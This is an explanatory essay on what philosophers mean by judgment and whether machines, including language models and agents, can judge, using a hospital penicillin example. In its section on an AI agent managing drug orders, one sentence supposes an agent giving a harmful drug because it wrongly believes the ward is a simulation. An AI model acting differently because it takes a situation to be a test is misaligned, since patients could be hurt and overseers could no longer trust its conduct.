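# Can machines have judgment? What philosophers mean by judgment and how it bears on general intelligence

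## What do philosophers mean by judgment, and why does it come up with AI?

In philosophy, judgment is the act of taking something to be true, or of deciding what to do, in a way that can be right or wrong. The word also covers the ability to do this and, when people praise someone's judgment, the skill of doing it well. Judgment comes up with artificial intelligence (AI) because of an old contrast between judging and calculating. Computers calculate, and for about fifty years people have argued over whether they can, or should, also judge.

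A hospital ward might have a rule to give penicillin for a particular infection unless the patient is allergic. A patient with this infection has a chart that lists no allergies, but is wearing an allergy bracelet marked "penicillin". A nurse arrives with the syringe, sees the bracelet and stops.

### The act, the ability and the excellence

In one sense, a judgment is an act, as when a nurse judges that a patient is allergic to penicillin. *Judgment*, by Brian Ball, describes it as a mental act that happens at a particular time and has an object, which here is that the patient is allergic. Ball's example is from William Golding's novel *Lord of the Flies*, where Ralph, in hiding, glimpses a painted hunter, judges that it is Bill, and then changes his mind. Judging is not quite the same as believing, because a belief is a state, and the nurse has beliefs about penicillin even when asleep.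 It also differs from asserting, which means saying something in one's own voice as true, since Ralph judged without speaking. Judging is harder to distinguish from guessing. Ball reports a proposal by the philosopher Ernest Sosa that people try to be right when they do either, but in judging they try to be right through competence, and reliably enough for the answer to count as knowledge.

Immanuel Kant called a single judgment an *Urteil* and the capacity to make one the *Urteilskraft*, or power of judgment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Theory of Judgment* explains. He defined this power as "the faculty of subsuming under rules", which means telling whether a given case falls under a given rule. The nurse, like everyone else on the ward, knows the rule about penicillin, but it takes this further ability to see that the rule doesn't apply to this patient, whatever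 is on the chart.

"Judgment" can also mean an excellence, which people usually call "good judgment". A colleague who reads the chart, takes the patient to have no allergies and gives the injection has also judged, but badly. Whether a system judges at all is a separate question from whether it judges well, and evidence on one may be no evidence on the other. A thermometer can be accurate for decades without taking anything to be true, so high scores do not by themselves show that a machine judges. Blunders do not show that it fails to judge either, since a gullible person judges constantly and is mostly wrong.

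Judgments can also be theoretical, about what is the case, or practical, about what to do in a particular situation, and this distinction cuts across the earlier ones. The judgment that the patient is allergic is theoretical, while the judgment to hold the injection and call the doctor is practical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kant's Theory of Judgment*, Kant held that the purpose of a theoretical judgment is to be true of the world, while practical judgments serve choices and decisions, including moral ones. Two nurses might agree about the allergy and still disagree about what to do if the patient were getting worse quickly and the pharmacy had no other drug.

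### How psychologists and economists use the word

Psychologists who study "judgment under uncertainty", a phrase Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous with a 1974 paper, use "judgment" to mean people's estimates of how likely or how large something is. They compare these estimates with the facts or the laws of probability to find bias and error. Researchers can test a program's estimates the same way, and learn a lot about its accuracy, without settling whether the program takes anything to be true.

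Economists use the word more narrowly. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, divide a decision into prediction and judgment. Someone has to choose an action x without knowing the state of the world θ. Prediction turns a signal s into probabilities for the possible states, F(θ|s). Judgment is the work of finding out the payoff u(x, θ) of each action in each state. The best choice is then the x that maximizes the expected payoff, ∫u(x, θ) dF(θ|s). Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose the chance of fraud is 2 percent, and approving an honest payment is worth $5 more to the bank than refusing it. If a fraud costs $200, the bank should approve, because 0.98 × $5 is more than 0.02 × $200. If a fraud costs $300, it should refuse, even though the prediction is the same.

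Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than show, that only people can work out the payoffs, and machines have since taken on some related tasks. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, discusses a commercial AI model whose makers want it to score, rank and check things cheaply and in bulk. He calls this machine evaluation, and reserves "organisational judgement" for working out which grounds matter and what to conclude from them. In both accounts, judgment is largely deciding what matters, which is only part of what philosophers mean by practical judgment. Practical judgment also involves noticing relevant facts. Even if a hospital had settled exactly how bad a missed dose is compared with an allergic reaction, its staff could still fail to notice a patient's allergy bracelet.

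### From Hobbes's reckoning to Weizenbaum's warning

The idea that reasoning might simply be calculation goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that reason "is nothing but Reckoning". By reckoning he meant adding and subtracting, which he thought could be done with much more than numbers. In his account, logicians add two names to make an affirmation and two affirmations to make a syllogism, and lawyers add laws and facts to find out what is right and wrong in people's actions. On this view, we are adding when we combine "patients with this infection and no allergies get penicillin" with "this patient has the infection and no allergies" to conclude "this patient gets penicillin", so a machine that can add might also be able to reason.

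Hobbes thought people needed more than reckoning. He compared a person who takes conclusions on trust to the master of a household who totals the bills without checking what each one is for. Near the end of the same chapter, he calls it a sign of folly to give up one's "natural judgement" for general sentences out of books, "subject to many exceptions", in any business where one has no infallible science to go by. The colleague who gave the injection reasoned correctly, but one of the premises was at fault. Much later, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used "reckoning" to mean what computers do so well, and denied that it amounts to judgment.

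Joseph Weizenbaum turned the contrast between judgment and calculation into a complaint about computers. In the 1960s, as a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a program that matched keywords in what people typed and turned their sentences back on them as a psychotherapist might. He was startled at how readily they confided in it. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, recounts that his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*, borrowed Hannah Arendt's remark that government policymakers who prided themselves on being rational "did not judge; they calculated". Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments. But he argued that nobody ought to give them such tasks, because even their correct decisions would rest "always and necessarily on bases no human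 being should be willing to accept".

So the book is not mainly about what computers can't do, although people often remember it that way. When the AI pioneer John McCarthy reviewed it as if it were, Weizenbaum replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) by quoting his own statement that he could see no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain. He did claim that computers learn from a different kind of experience than humans do, and that their intelligence must therefore remain alien to some human affairs.

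The philosopher James Moor found this unconvincing. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he replied that an outsider may lack information without lacking competence, and that an informed outsider can decide very well. A computer never has a bacterial infection, but it might be very good at decisions about them. Moor proposed finding out how good it is from its record of decisions and, where people disagree about which decisions are correct, from the justifications it gives. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program with more than 200 rules for choosing antibiotics. It could explain how it reached a recommendation, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its choice of therapy acceptable in 75 percent of cases.

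Moor is right that Weizenbaum never showed why the bases had to be unacceptable "always and necessarily". But a record and a set of justifications are evidence of competence, and someone can accept all of that evidence and still doubt that the machine judges at all. MYCIN also had a limitation that bears on the bedside scene. It asked about allergies, but it put the question to the physician, who might well have copied the answer from the chart.

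### Language models and agents

In 1979 Moor said that for most intellectual activities, nobody yet knew whether computers would match people. For many of those activities, we now know that they can. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the leading large language models have equalled or beaten human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. These models work quite differently from MYCIN because nobody writes their rules.

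A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetical units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "the patient is allergic to", the token for "penicillin" might get a fairly high probability and "Tuesday" a tiny one. To produce text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Developers first train the network on a vast body of text and code, often trillions of words, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. They then train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it responds as an assistant instead of just continuing text.

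Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that an LLM cannot judge because it only predicts words. The training goal explains how an LLM got its weights, but it does not fully explain what the LLM does with them, and later training aims at more than prediction. Exposing the fallacy does not establish that LLMs do judge. Answering that question still takes philosophical argument and experiments on trained models.

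An AI agent is an LLM, or a system built around one, that can act as well as answer. Some of its outputs are commands, such as to open a chart or order a drug. Ordinary software carries these out and returns the results to the model, which then takes the next step, until the task is finished or someone intervenes. MYCIN gave advice that a physician could ignore, but an agent with the right permissions can order the drug itself, which makes practical judgment more pressing than it was in Weizenbaum's day.

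### Original and derived intentionality

Nearly every argument about machine judgment also involves intentionality, which is the philosophical term for being about something. A belief can be about icebergs, though an iceberg is not about anything. The term has little to do with intending things. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, set out a common view on which words and pictures have only derived intentionality, meaning that they are about things only because people use them to mean something. The thoughts of those people have original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. On this view, an encyclopedia has only derived intentionality, even if someone puts it on a computer and gets it to answer questions.

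Their best example is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the mechanism enters a state that one might describe as "genuine quarter here". Sometimes a slug triggers the same state, and the owners call that a mistake. Suppose the machine is moved to Panama to take a local coin so similar to a quarter in weight and size that the mechanism cannot tell them apart. It works exactly as before, but accepting an American quarter now counts as the mistake. Since nothing inside the machine has changed, the difference between right and wrong comes from the people using it.

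Anything that judges must be able to get things wrong. If a machine's errors are errors only by its users' standards, the judging seems to be theirs too. An LLM may seem to be such a machine because it gets its words from human writing, and some of the philosophers whom Millière and Buckner survey hold that its output has only inherited meaning. Others think training can give a network's internal states the function of tracking something, so that a state that fails to track it is in error whether or not anyone notices. The distinction between original and inherited intentionality is also open to doubt. Dennett and Haugeland call the case against original intentionality in artifacts a persuasive theme and "not really an argument", and they find it promising to deny that even human mental states have original intentionality. If that is right, neither the drinks machine nor the nurse has it.

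### An agent on the ward

Suppose that an AI agent now manages the drug orders. It has the chart, the rule and a camera image of the patient, and it cancels the penicillin. Did it judge that the patient was allergic? Finding those words in its log would hardly settle the matter, because the same words can occur in a quotation or a supposition without anyone taking them to be true. The hospital could add a clause about bracelets to the rule, but someone or something would still have to recognize that this strip of plastic is an allergy bracelet and that it belongs to this patient, and further clauses may not be able to do that. Cancelling the order also leaves an infection to treat. Knowing whether to wait, switch drugs or wake the consultant seems to take experience, and it is unclear how much of that a machine could pick up from examples.

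A chart can be wrong about the patient it describes. If a camera image contradicted the chart, a system whose only standard was agreement among its records could restore agreement by discarding the image. Some philosophers hold that a system judges only if it holds itself to the facts about the patient rather than to the records, which is close to what Smith finds missing in reckoning. Others emphasize what happens afterwards, when the doctor asks why the patient missed a dose and the nurse has to defend the decision or take it back. An AI agent can also give reasons, but it takes experiments to find out whether the bracelet it cites affected its decision or whether it would have cancelled the order anyway. The agent might even give the drug because it wrongly believes that the ward is a simulation and nobody can be hurt. And if it handled everything on the ward as well as the best nurse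 there, one could still ask whether general intelligence requires anything more.

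## What is it to judge that something is so?

A nurse who wonders whether a patient is allergic to penicillin already has a complete thought in mind, one that is either true or false. She makes a judgment only when she settles which it is. A machine might therefore represent "the patient is allergic" without judging it to be true. Gottlob Frege, the German logician who helped found modern logic, gave a precise account of the difference between having a thought and judging it true. A century earlier, Kant had asked how separate ideas come to form a single claim about the world.

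### Thinking a thought and taking it to be true

Frege separated judging from grasping a thought, which comes before it, and from asserting the thought, which may follow. In a draft on logic from 1897, excerpted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he wrote, "When we inwardly recognize that a thought is true, we are making a judgement". To assert is to communicate this recognition, which involves other people and whatever the speaker owes them. By a "thought" Frege meant what a sentence expresses, not an event in someone's head, so two nurses can grasp the same thought even if one accepts it and the other rejects it.

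His notation has a special sign for judging. A horizontal line in front of a formula presents a thought, and a vertical stroke at the left end of the line marks the thought as judged, which gives the sign ⊢. Let p be "the patient is allergic" and q be "the injection will cause a reaction". A nurse who knows about allergies can write:

⊢ (if p then q)

The sign ⊢ applies to the whole conditional. The nurse judges that if p is true, so is q, but may not know whether p is true. On seeing the allergy bracelet, the nurse can add ⊢ p and conclude ⊢ q. This inference works only if p is the same thought in the conditional and in ⊢ p, since otherwise p would be ambiguous. So taking p to be true is something a thinker does with p, and cannot be part of p itself.

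Adding words to a sentence doesn't turn it into a judgment either. Frege observed that "It is true that 2 is prime" adds nothing to "2 is prime", and we can put "it is true that" inside an "if" clause without judging anything. An actor can swear on stage that every word is true without judging that it is. Likewise, a program doesn't make its output a judgment by printing "true", or even Frege's own sign for judgment, next to it.

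Computers can do the bookkeeping that the sign requires. A theorem-proving program keeps the lines it has established separate from those it is only assuming, and it infers q only when it has established both p and "if p then q". If taking something to be true just means giving it this role in inference and action, the program already does this in a thin sense. But Frege's phrase "recognize that a thought is true" suggests something more. A program that accepts whatever premises its users type in doesn't seem to recognize anything, although people also take many premises on trust.

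For Frege, truth belongs to a thought and not to the process by which someone grasps it. He compared the dance of atoms in his own brain to an eddy in a river, and thought it absurd to call either of them true. Pointing out that a computer contains only currents and numbers therefore does little to show that it cannot judge, because a look inside a skull would find only cells. But Frege did not explain how any physical process grasps a thought, and anyone trying to build a judging machine would need to know that.

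### Kant on the unity of a judgment

The judgment that a patient is allergic to penicillin can be wrong, but the list "patient, penicillin, allergy" can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians before Kant tended to define a judgment as the representation of a relation between two concepts, and Kant found two faults with this definition. It doesn't fit "if" and "either–or" judgments, which relate whole judgments to each other, and it doesn't explain how a judgment differs from a list.

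Kant explains judgment through the word "is". In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), he contrasts "when I carry a body, I feel a pressure of weight" with "the body is heavy". The first sentence reports that two things have gone together in my experience. The second attributes weight to the body whether or not I am carrying it, and so claims to hold for anyone. If I am weak from illness and the body is actually light, the second is false but the first may still be true. Anyone who says the first sentence aloud also makes a claim, about themselves, but Kant is concerned with the association behind it. An animal might have a habit of expecting weight when lifting things, but that habit is not yet a claim about the things. Kant calls judgments that make such a claim "objectively valid". False judgments can be objectively valid too, because the term means that a judgment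 can be true or false, not that it is true.

The binding also needs a single thinker who has both ideas. If one nurse thinks of the patient in bed four and another thinks of penicillin allergy, nobody has judged that the patient in bed four is allergic. Kant expressed this by saying that an "I think" must be *able* to accompany all my representations. The nurse who sees the bracelet probably doesn't think "I think the patient is allergic", but could, and could then notice that this conflicts with something else the nurse thinks, such as that the chart is accurate.

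Frege holds that judging something requires taking it to be true, but Kant does not. Kant counts "possibly, the patient is allergic" as a judgment. He also holds that a conditional relates two judgments, so he counts the p in "if p then q" as a judgment, while Frege considers it only a thought. A machine could therefore meet Kant's conditions for judgment without meeting Frege's.

Predication is the easiest of Kant's conditions for a machine to meet, at least on the surface. A hospital database that links a patient's number to the entry "allergic to penicillin" has stored something with the form of a subject and a predicate, though perhaps only the staff who read it make a claim with it. Making a claim about an object is harder. Software that learns which sensor reading tends to follow which has something like the habit of expecting weight. To judge that "the body is heavy", it would have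 to treat the readings as signs of things that exist even when no sensor is detecting them. To meet the condition of self-consciousness, it would also have to unite all of this in a single point of view. Richard Evans, a computer scientist at DeepMind and Imperial College London, has tried to build a program along these lines.

### The Apperception Engine

"Apperception" is Kant's term for the self-consciousness that the "I think" expresses. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, use the term for the process of combining sensory information into a coherent whole. Their program, the Apperception Engine, takes a series of sensor readings and searches for a theory that explains them. They argue that making sense of the readings consists in having the right kind of theory, while predicting the next reading is a sign of having done so.

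A theory here has four parts: a list of the kinds of objects and properties there are, an initial state, rules for how things change, and constraints on what can be true together. Running the rules from the initial state produces a complete history, and the theory explains the readings if they all appear in that history. The theory must also be unified, which Evans and colleagues define by four conditions. A chain of relations must connect each pair of objects (spatial unity). Every property and relation must appear in a constraint (conceptual unity), such as on(X) ⊕ off(X), which means that every object is either on or off, but not both. Every momentary state must satisfy all the constraints and the rules about what holds at a single moment (static unity). Causal rules that apply to all objects at all times must link each state to the next (temporal unity).

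In their worked example there are two sensors, a and b, and ten moments, with some readings missing. Sensor a repeats the pattern off, on, on, and sensor b does the same one moment later. Several theories fit. In one, each sensor is a little device that cycles through three hidden states. In another, the sensors travel across black and white cells. A third theory adds an object c that no sensor ever detects, and arranges a, b and c in a ring where each passes its state to the next:

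- if r(X, Y) and on(X), then on(Y) at the next moment
- if r(X, Y) and off(X), then off(Y) at the next moment

Here r(X, Y) means that Y comes after X in the ring. By the engine's measure, the three theories have sizes 16, 17 and 12. The engine selects the smallest, which is the one with the unseen object. That theory also fills gaps in the readings. For instance, it implies that sensor a was off at the fifth moment, when a gave no reading. The step from two flickering sensors to a hidden third object resembles Kant's step from feeling weight to judging that a body is heavy.

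*The Apperception Engine* (Evans, 2022) connects the program more closely to Kant. Evans's example is seeing that a jumper is dirty, which requires taking the jumper as the thing and the dirtiness as its property, not the reverse. On his reading of Kant, only a judgment such as "some jumper is dirty" can fix these roles. Seeing the jumper as first clean and then dirty takes a causal judgment, such as that wallowing in mud dirties clothes, and seeing the two conditions as incompatible takes an "either–or" judgment. Kant also noticed that someone looking over a large house sees its parts one after another, yet judges that they exist at the same time. In Evans's version, fifty noisy readings from two light sensors arrive one at a time, and the program must work out which neighbouring readings belong to the same moment, from 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) possible groupings.

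In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020), Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested the program on five kinds of task. They counted an answer as correct only if every missing value was right.

| Kind of task | What the program had to work out | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | The next state of a ring of 11 on/off cells | 256 | 97.3% |
| Rhythms and tunes | The next loudness of every drum or note | 30 | 73.3% |
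| Letter sequences | The next letter | 30 | 76.7% |
| Binding | The next readings of light and touch sensors attached to the same cells | 20 | 85.0% |
| Occlusion | Where moving objects were while hidden from view | 20 | 90.0% |

On the first three kinds, two small neural networks each solved less than 20 percent. However, each network could train only on the one short sequence it had to complete, because that was all the engine saw. Evans and colleagues defend this as the only fair comparison and accept that it explains the networks' weak results. Predicting that nothing would change beat both networks on the automata and the letters. The comparison therefore shows that the engine can learn from very little data, but gives little evidence about what networks can do with more. Evans and colleagues' claim of "human-level performance" on letter sequences is also weaker than it sounds, because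 it relies on a separate study of 25 students who worked on a dozen such problems, and the engine was given the order of the alphabet.

The most important test for Kant's account is removing the unity conditions. Evans and colleagues say in their introduction that performance drops noticeably when they turn off any one of the four, but they report results for only two. Without conceptual unity, accuracy on the automata fell from 97.3 to 5.3 percent. Without spatial unity, it fell only to 95.7 percent, and accuracy on rhythms and tunes didn't change. The large fall has a fairly mundane cause. In the engine's language, a fact persists until an incompatible fact replaces it, so if no facts are incompatible, nothing ever stops being true. This supports the Kantian idea that having a concept involves knowing what it excludes, but it offers little support for the rest of the scheme.

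The engine meets two of the conditions for judgment, since it predicates properties of objects and its theories go beyond its readings. Whether it is self-conscious is less clear. The theory it found for the two light sensors has symbols for sensors, regions of space and an invented object, but none for the engine itself. Evans replies that, for Kant, the conditions for a coherent view of one world are the same as the conditions for there being a self who has that view. If so, Evans did not need to add an "I" separately. But he also says that the engine receives its whole input at once, and would have to build a new theory from scratch if one more reading came in. Unlike a nurse who discovers a patient's allergy, the engine has no lasting view to revise, so it is hard to see whose view the theory is.

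Compston (2024) reviews *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Hyeongjoo Kim and Dieter Schönecker, which contains Evans's chapter. He takes Evans to claim that, if Kant was right, Kant's metaphysics could be the basis for an AI that is in some essential respects a person like us. Scores for completing short sequences could not establish such a broad claim.

All this work predates the general use of LLMs. Soeteman (2022) extended the engine in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, trying to bring it closer to the *Critique*. Meanwhile, most AI research went in the opposite direction. Developers don't write Kant's unity conditions into an LLM, so whatever coherence it has comes from its training. We can learn almost nothing about such a model from comparisons with networks that had seen a single sequence of under 300 bits.

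### Do a classifier's numbers fit Kant's forms?

Kant sorted the forms of judgment under four headings, and every judgment has one form under each. Under quantity, a judgment is about all things of a kind, some of them or a single one. Under quality, it is that a thing has a property, that it does not have it, or that it has a negative property, as in "the apple is non-red". Under relation, it is a simple statement, an "if–then" or an "either–or". Under modality, it is that something may be, is or must be so.

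In *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective*, Seo (2024) argues that the output of an image classifier has no definite place in this table. If a network outputs 1 for a picture with a human face and 0 for one without, the 1 might mean that this image has a face, or that all images of this type do. The 0 might mean "this does not have a human face" or "this has a nonhuman face". If the categories are car, dog and cat, the network may output "dog" because it recognized a dog, or because it ruled out car and cat without having any concept of a dog.

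Seo's argument about modality concerns softmax, the function that usually produces a classifier's final numbers. Softmax turns each of the network's raw scores zᵢ into exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so the results are all positive and add up to 1. Scores of 0 for "dog" and 0.53 for "cat" become about 37 and 63 percent. Seo holds that softmax forces every answer into the form "this may be a cat", even where a person would say that it is one, or that it must be.

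The argument about modality seems to me too quick a reading of the numbers if it treats a probability as a form of judgment. — 

A forecaster who says the chance of rain is 70 percent is stating without qualification what the chance is. Seo's example of a judgment of possibility, "We can draw a circle", involves no number.

The point about ambiguity is better, but it needs qualifying. If a doctor asks whether there is a rash and the nurse nods, the nod has no quantity or quality of its own. The question supplies them, and nobody doubts that the nurse has judged. But the nurse can say which judgment the nod expressed, while the classifier can't say which judgment its output expressed. If nothing inside the classifier settles this either, there may be no fact about what it judged. Seo mostly leaves that issue aside and asks how people can interpret what machines produce.

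### Systems that output sentences

An LLM's sentences can be classified in Kant's table of judgments. For example, the grammar of "Some patients on this ward may be allergic" expresses a quantity, quality, relation and modality. Seo grants that even image-captioning programs produce explicit subjects and predicates.

An LLM still uses softmax, but the resulting probabilities apply to the next token, not to the claim. The model might give a probability of 99 percent to "may" in "the patient may be allergic", and only 40 percent to "must" in "the patient must be allergic" because "has to" would do as well. The first sentence is still the more tentative claim, even though the model gave its word a higher probability. So the objection from the table has some force against a bare classifier but largely fails against a system that writes sentences.

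Another of Seo's arguments does apply here. An LLM can use the word "I" fluently, and even describe what selves do, without having everything that a self involves. Seo illustrates this with a small experiment in which a network had to classify a moving ball as faster or slower than average, using video from a moving camera. To do this well, the network must separate the camera's motion from the ball's, much as an animal chasing prey must separate its own motion from the prey's. The experiment is meant to show that some abilities connected with a self may lie outside language, where a conversation would not reveal their absence. Seo does not offer the result as evidence of self-consciousness.

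Kant's condition is that one thinker must hold the judgments together. A nurse can meet it without ever saying "I", and an LLM does not meet it just by writing "I think the patient is allergic". With an LLM, it is hard to say what the one thinker would be. A hospital might run the same model in a hundred conversations at once. Within a conversation, the earlier text affects each new word, so a statement about an allergy can affect a later one about treatment. Nothing passes between the conversations unless other software carries it. The "I" might belong to the weights, which all the conversations share, or to each conversation separately, and Kant did not write his text to settle which.

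Frege's question, whether anyone takes the sentence to be true, is also still open. An LLM might write "the patient is allergic to penicillin" in a discharge note and again in a short story. The sentence is the same, so if the model judges only in the first case, the difference must lie in how it came to write the sentence or in what it does with it afterward.

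## Why do rules need judgment to apply them?

A nurse may know the penicillin rule by heart, believe it, and still fail to notice that this patient is an exception to it. Learning another rule might help, but the nurse would have to apply that one too. Kant used this observation to argue that no set of rules, however large, can replace judgment. Nearly two centuries later, his argument became one of the main philosophical arguments against AI.

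### Kant's regress

The *Critique of Pure Reason* makes this argument in a few pages (A132–134/B171–174). To use the penicillin rule, the nurse has to tell whether the patient is allergic. A second rule might be that anyone wearing an allergy bracelet marked with a drug counts as allergic to it. But then the nurse has to tell whether the plastic strip on the patient's wrist is an allergy bracelet. A third rule could describe allergy bracelets as red with black print, and the nurse would have to tell whether this strip is red, perhaps in dim light. Each new rule is general, so it leaves the nurse with another case to recognize. If recognizing a case always took another rule, nobody could ever apply any rule. People do apply rules, so at some point they must recognize that a case falls under a rule without using another rule.

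Kant held that there can be no rules for the application of rules, a view that Dunn (2020), in *What is orientation in judgment?*, traces to an early note on logic. At first Kant left the application of rules to "healthy understanding", or roughly common sense. In the *Critique* he assigned it to a faculty of its own, the power of judgment, which he called a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A doctor, a judge or a politician may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them and still make mistakes in applying them. Kant says such people may lack the talent, which he calls stupidity and thinks incurable, or they may have had too little practice with examples and real business. He compares examples to the walking frame in which a toddler learns to walk.

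The regress applies to concepts as well as hospital rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant took a concept to be, among other things, a rule for classifying and organizing what we perceive, so even calling something red means applying a rule. He also introduced "schemata", which are supplementary rules for interpreting concepts in terms of shapes and images. His own argument seems to forbid this, because if the nurse had to consult a schema to recognize a bracelet, applying the schema would raise the same problem. Kant can avoid the regress only if a schema describes how the imagination works when someone recognizes a thing, and is not an instruction that the person looks up. He did call schematism an art hidden in the depths of the human soul, which suggests that people don't consult schemata as instructions. But then a process can conform to a rule without anyone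 applying the rule, which matters a good deal when the process runs on a computer.

### Wittgenstein's pupil

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagined a pupil who has learned to write out number series. Asked to keep adding 2, the pupil does so correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely replies that the series is continuing in the same way. The pupil seems to have understood the order as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". The numbers up to 1000 fit both that rule and the teacher's. The teacher can explain further, but only with more words and examples, which the pupil can also take in an unexpected way.

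Wittgenstein pointed out that if following a rule always means interpreting it, then any action can be made to fit the rule on some interpretation and to conflict with it on another, so "right" and "wrong" lose their meaning. Kant had asked how a person applies a rule to a particular case. Wittgenstein's paradox raises the question of what makes one application correct, even for someone who applies the rule without hesitation.

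The philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), gave the worry a mathematical form. He defined an odd operation called "quus":

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x ⊕ y = 5

Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are smaller than 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. Nothing in their earlier answers establishes that 125 is right and 5 is wrong.

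Wittgenstein answered that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which shows in what we call following the rule or going against it in actual cases. People acquire this grasp through training, in a community with customs of counting, measuring and correcting one another. When they run out of justifications, they just go on applying the rule. This resembles Kant's idea of judgment as a talent, but Wittgenstein added that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it, so the feeling of seeing the answer cannot guarantee that it is correct.

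### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

In the 1960s and 1970s, many AI researchers tried to produce intelligence by giving computers facts and explicit rules for using them. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the regress of rules as an engineering objection to this programme. He argued that rules about everyday life hold only "everything else being equal", and that nobody can list everything else. The penicillin rule, for example, holds only if the syringe contains penicillin, the patient has not just had a dose, and the person on the bed is the patient. A programmer can add a clause for each of these conditions, but each clause will have its own exceptions. People who try to write ethics down as rules face a similar difficulty.

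Dreyfus thought the deeper problem was deciding what is relevant. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its past results and its jockey. But occasionally the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or a quarrel the jockey has just had with the owner, decides the race. A program could store millions of such facts, but it would still need a way to find the few that matter today. Which facts matter depends on the situation, and the program would have to pick out the situation's relevant features before it could recognize the situation. So there is a regress of contexts as well as a regress of rules. Dreyfus believed that people avoid this second regress because they are always already in a situation, with bodies, needs and skills that make some things stand out.

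Checking every fact for relevance doesn't help. Daniel Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. Its designers have taught it to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, adding to a list of thousands of implications to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

MYCIN, a program for choosing antibiotics, avoided the problem because its designers had decided in advance which facts mattered, and a physician typed them in. Such programs could do well in a narrow field, but Dreyfus was right that they would not develop common sense.

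### From "not by rules" to "not by machine"

Judgment cannot consist of rules all the way down, but this regress applies to anything that uses rules, including nurses. It would be a reason to deny judgment to computers in particular only if they had to consult a rule at every step, and they don't. When a processor reaches an instruction to add two numbers, it does not look up how to obey the instruction. Its circuits are connected so that the voltages for the two numbers produce the voltages for their sum. A theorem-proving program can also get from p and "if p then q" to q without a further premise that permits the step, because the step is part of how the program runs.

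A follower of Kant could reply that executing an instruction is not applying a rule to a case. If a hospital program withholds penicillin whenever the allergy field contains a 1, somebody has already seen the patient's allergy bracelet and entered the 1, and that was the step that took judgment. This is true of MYCIN, but not of a neural network that takes in a camera image and outputs the 1 itself. Developers train such a network on thousands of labelled photographs rather than writing a rule for recognizing bracelets. The computer still follows exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. A researcher might discover a formula that describes which images the network accepts, but it wouldn't follow that the network uses it, just as a planet, in Dreyfus's example, does not solve the equations that describe its orbit.

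Dreyfus did not think the regress ruled out every possible machine. He allowed that a computer might in principle simulate the physics of a brain, though he doubted that anyone could do it in practice. In his introduction to a 1992 edition of the book, he accepted that neural networks can learn from examples without storing rules for the task. But he objected that a network might generalize from its examples in ways that people find absurd, because what strikes us as similar depends on our bodies and needs. Kant thought people improve their judgment through plenty of examples and practice on real cases, which sounds rather like how neural networks are trained. Kant's regress is therefore a better argument against MYCIN than against the systems that replaced it.

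### Whose mistake is it?

The regress is still relevant to trained networks. Suppose that in the training photographs every allergy bracelet is red and every other bracelet is white. The labels fit two rules equally well, "find the allergy bracelets" and "find the red bracelets". On the ward, a patient at risk of falling wears a red bracelet, and the network outputs "allergy". It may have misapplied the first rule or correctly applied the second, just as Wittgenstein's pupil may have misunderstood "add 2" or correctly followed a different rule. More photographs would rule out this confusion, but a finite collection of examples always fits more than one rule.

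Kripke argued that a person's dispositions can't settle which rule the person is following, because they settle only what the person *will* answer, not what the person *should* answer. He made the same argument about machines. A calculator with a damaged circuit prints wrong sums, but a complete physical description of the calculator covers the damaged circuit in the same way as every other part. If the right answer were whatever the calculator printed, it could never print a wrong one, so we need some idea of what it is supposed to do before we can call the circuit damaged.

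The labels used to train a network can't provide the missing standard, because whoever labelled the photographs may have mistaken some of the bracelets. Training penalizes any departure from the labels, so a network that reproduced them perfectly would get a perfect score and still be wrong about any mislabelled bracelets. Correct application therefore requires a standard beyond what the system does or what its trainers rewarded. For bracelets, part of that standard is the hospital's convention about colours. For allergies, it is the patient's immune system, which no convention can alter.

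The same is true of the nurse, whose habits aren't correct merely because they are habits. Wittgenstein looked to shared practices for the standard of correctness, while Haugeland looked to a commitment to the standards that settle what can count as an object of a given kind. The regress leaves open whether a machine could come under such a standard in its own right or only through the people who use it.

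### When there is no rule to apply

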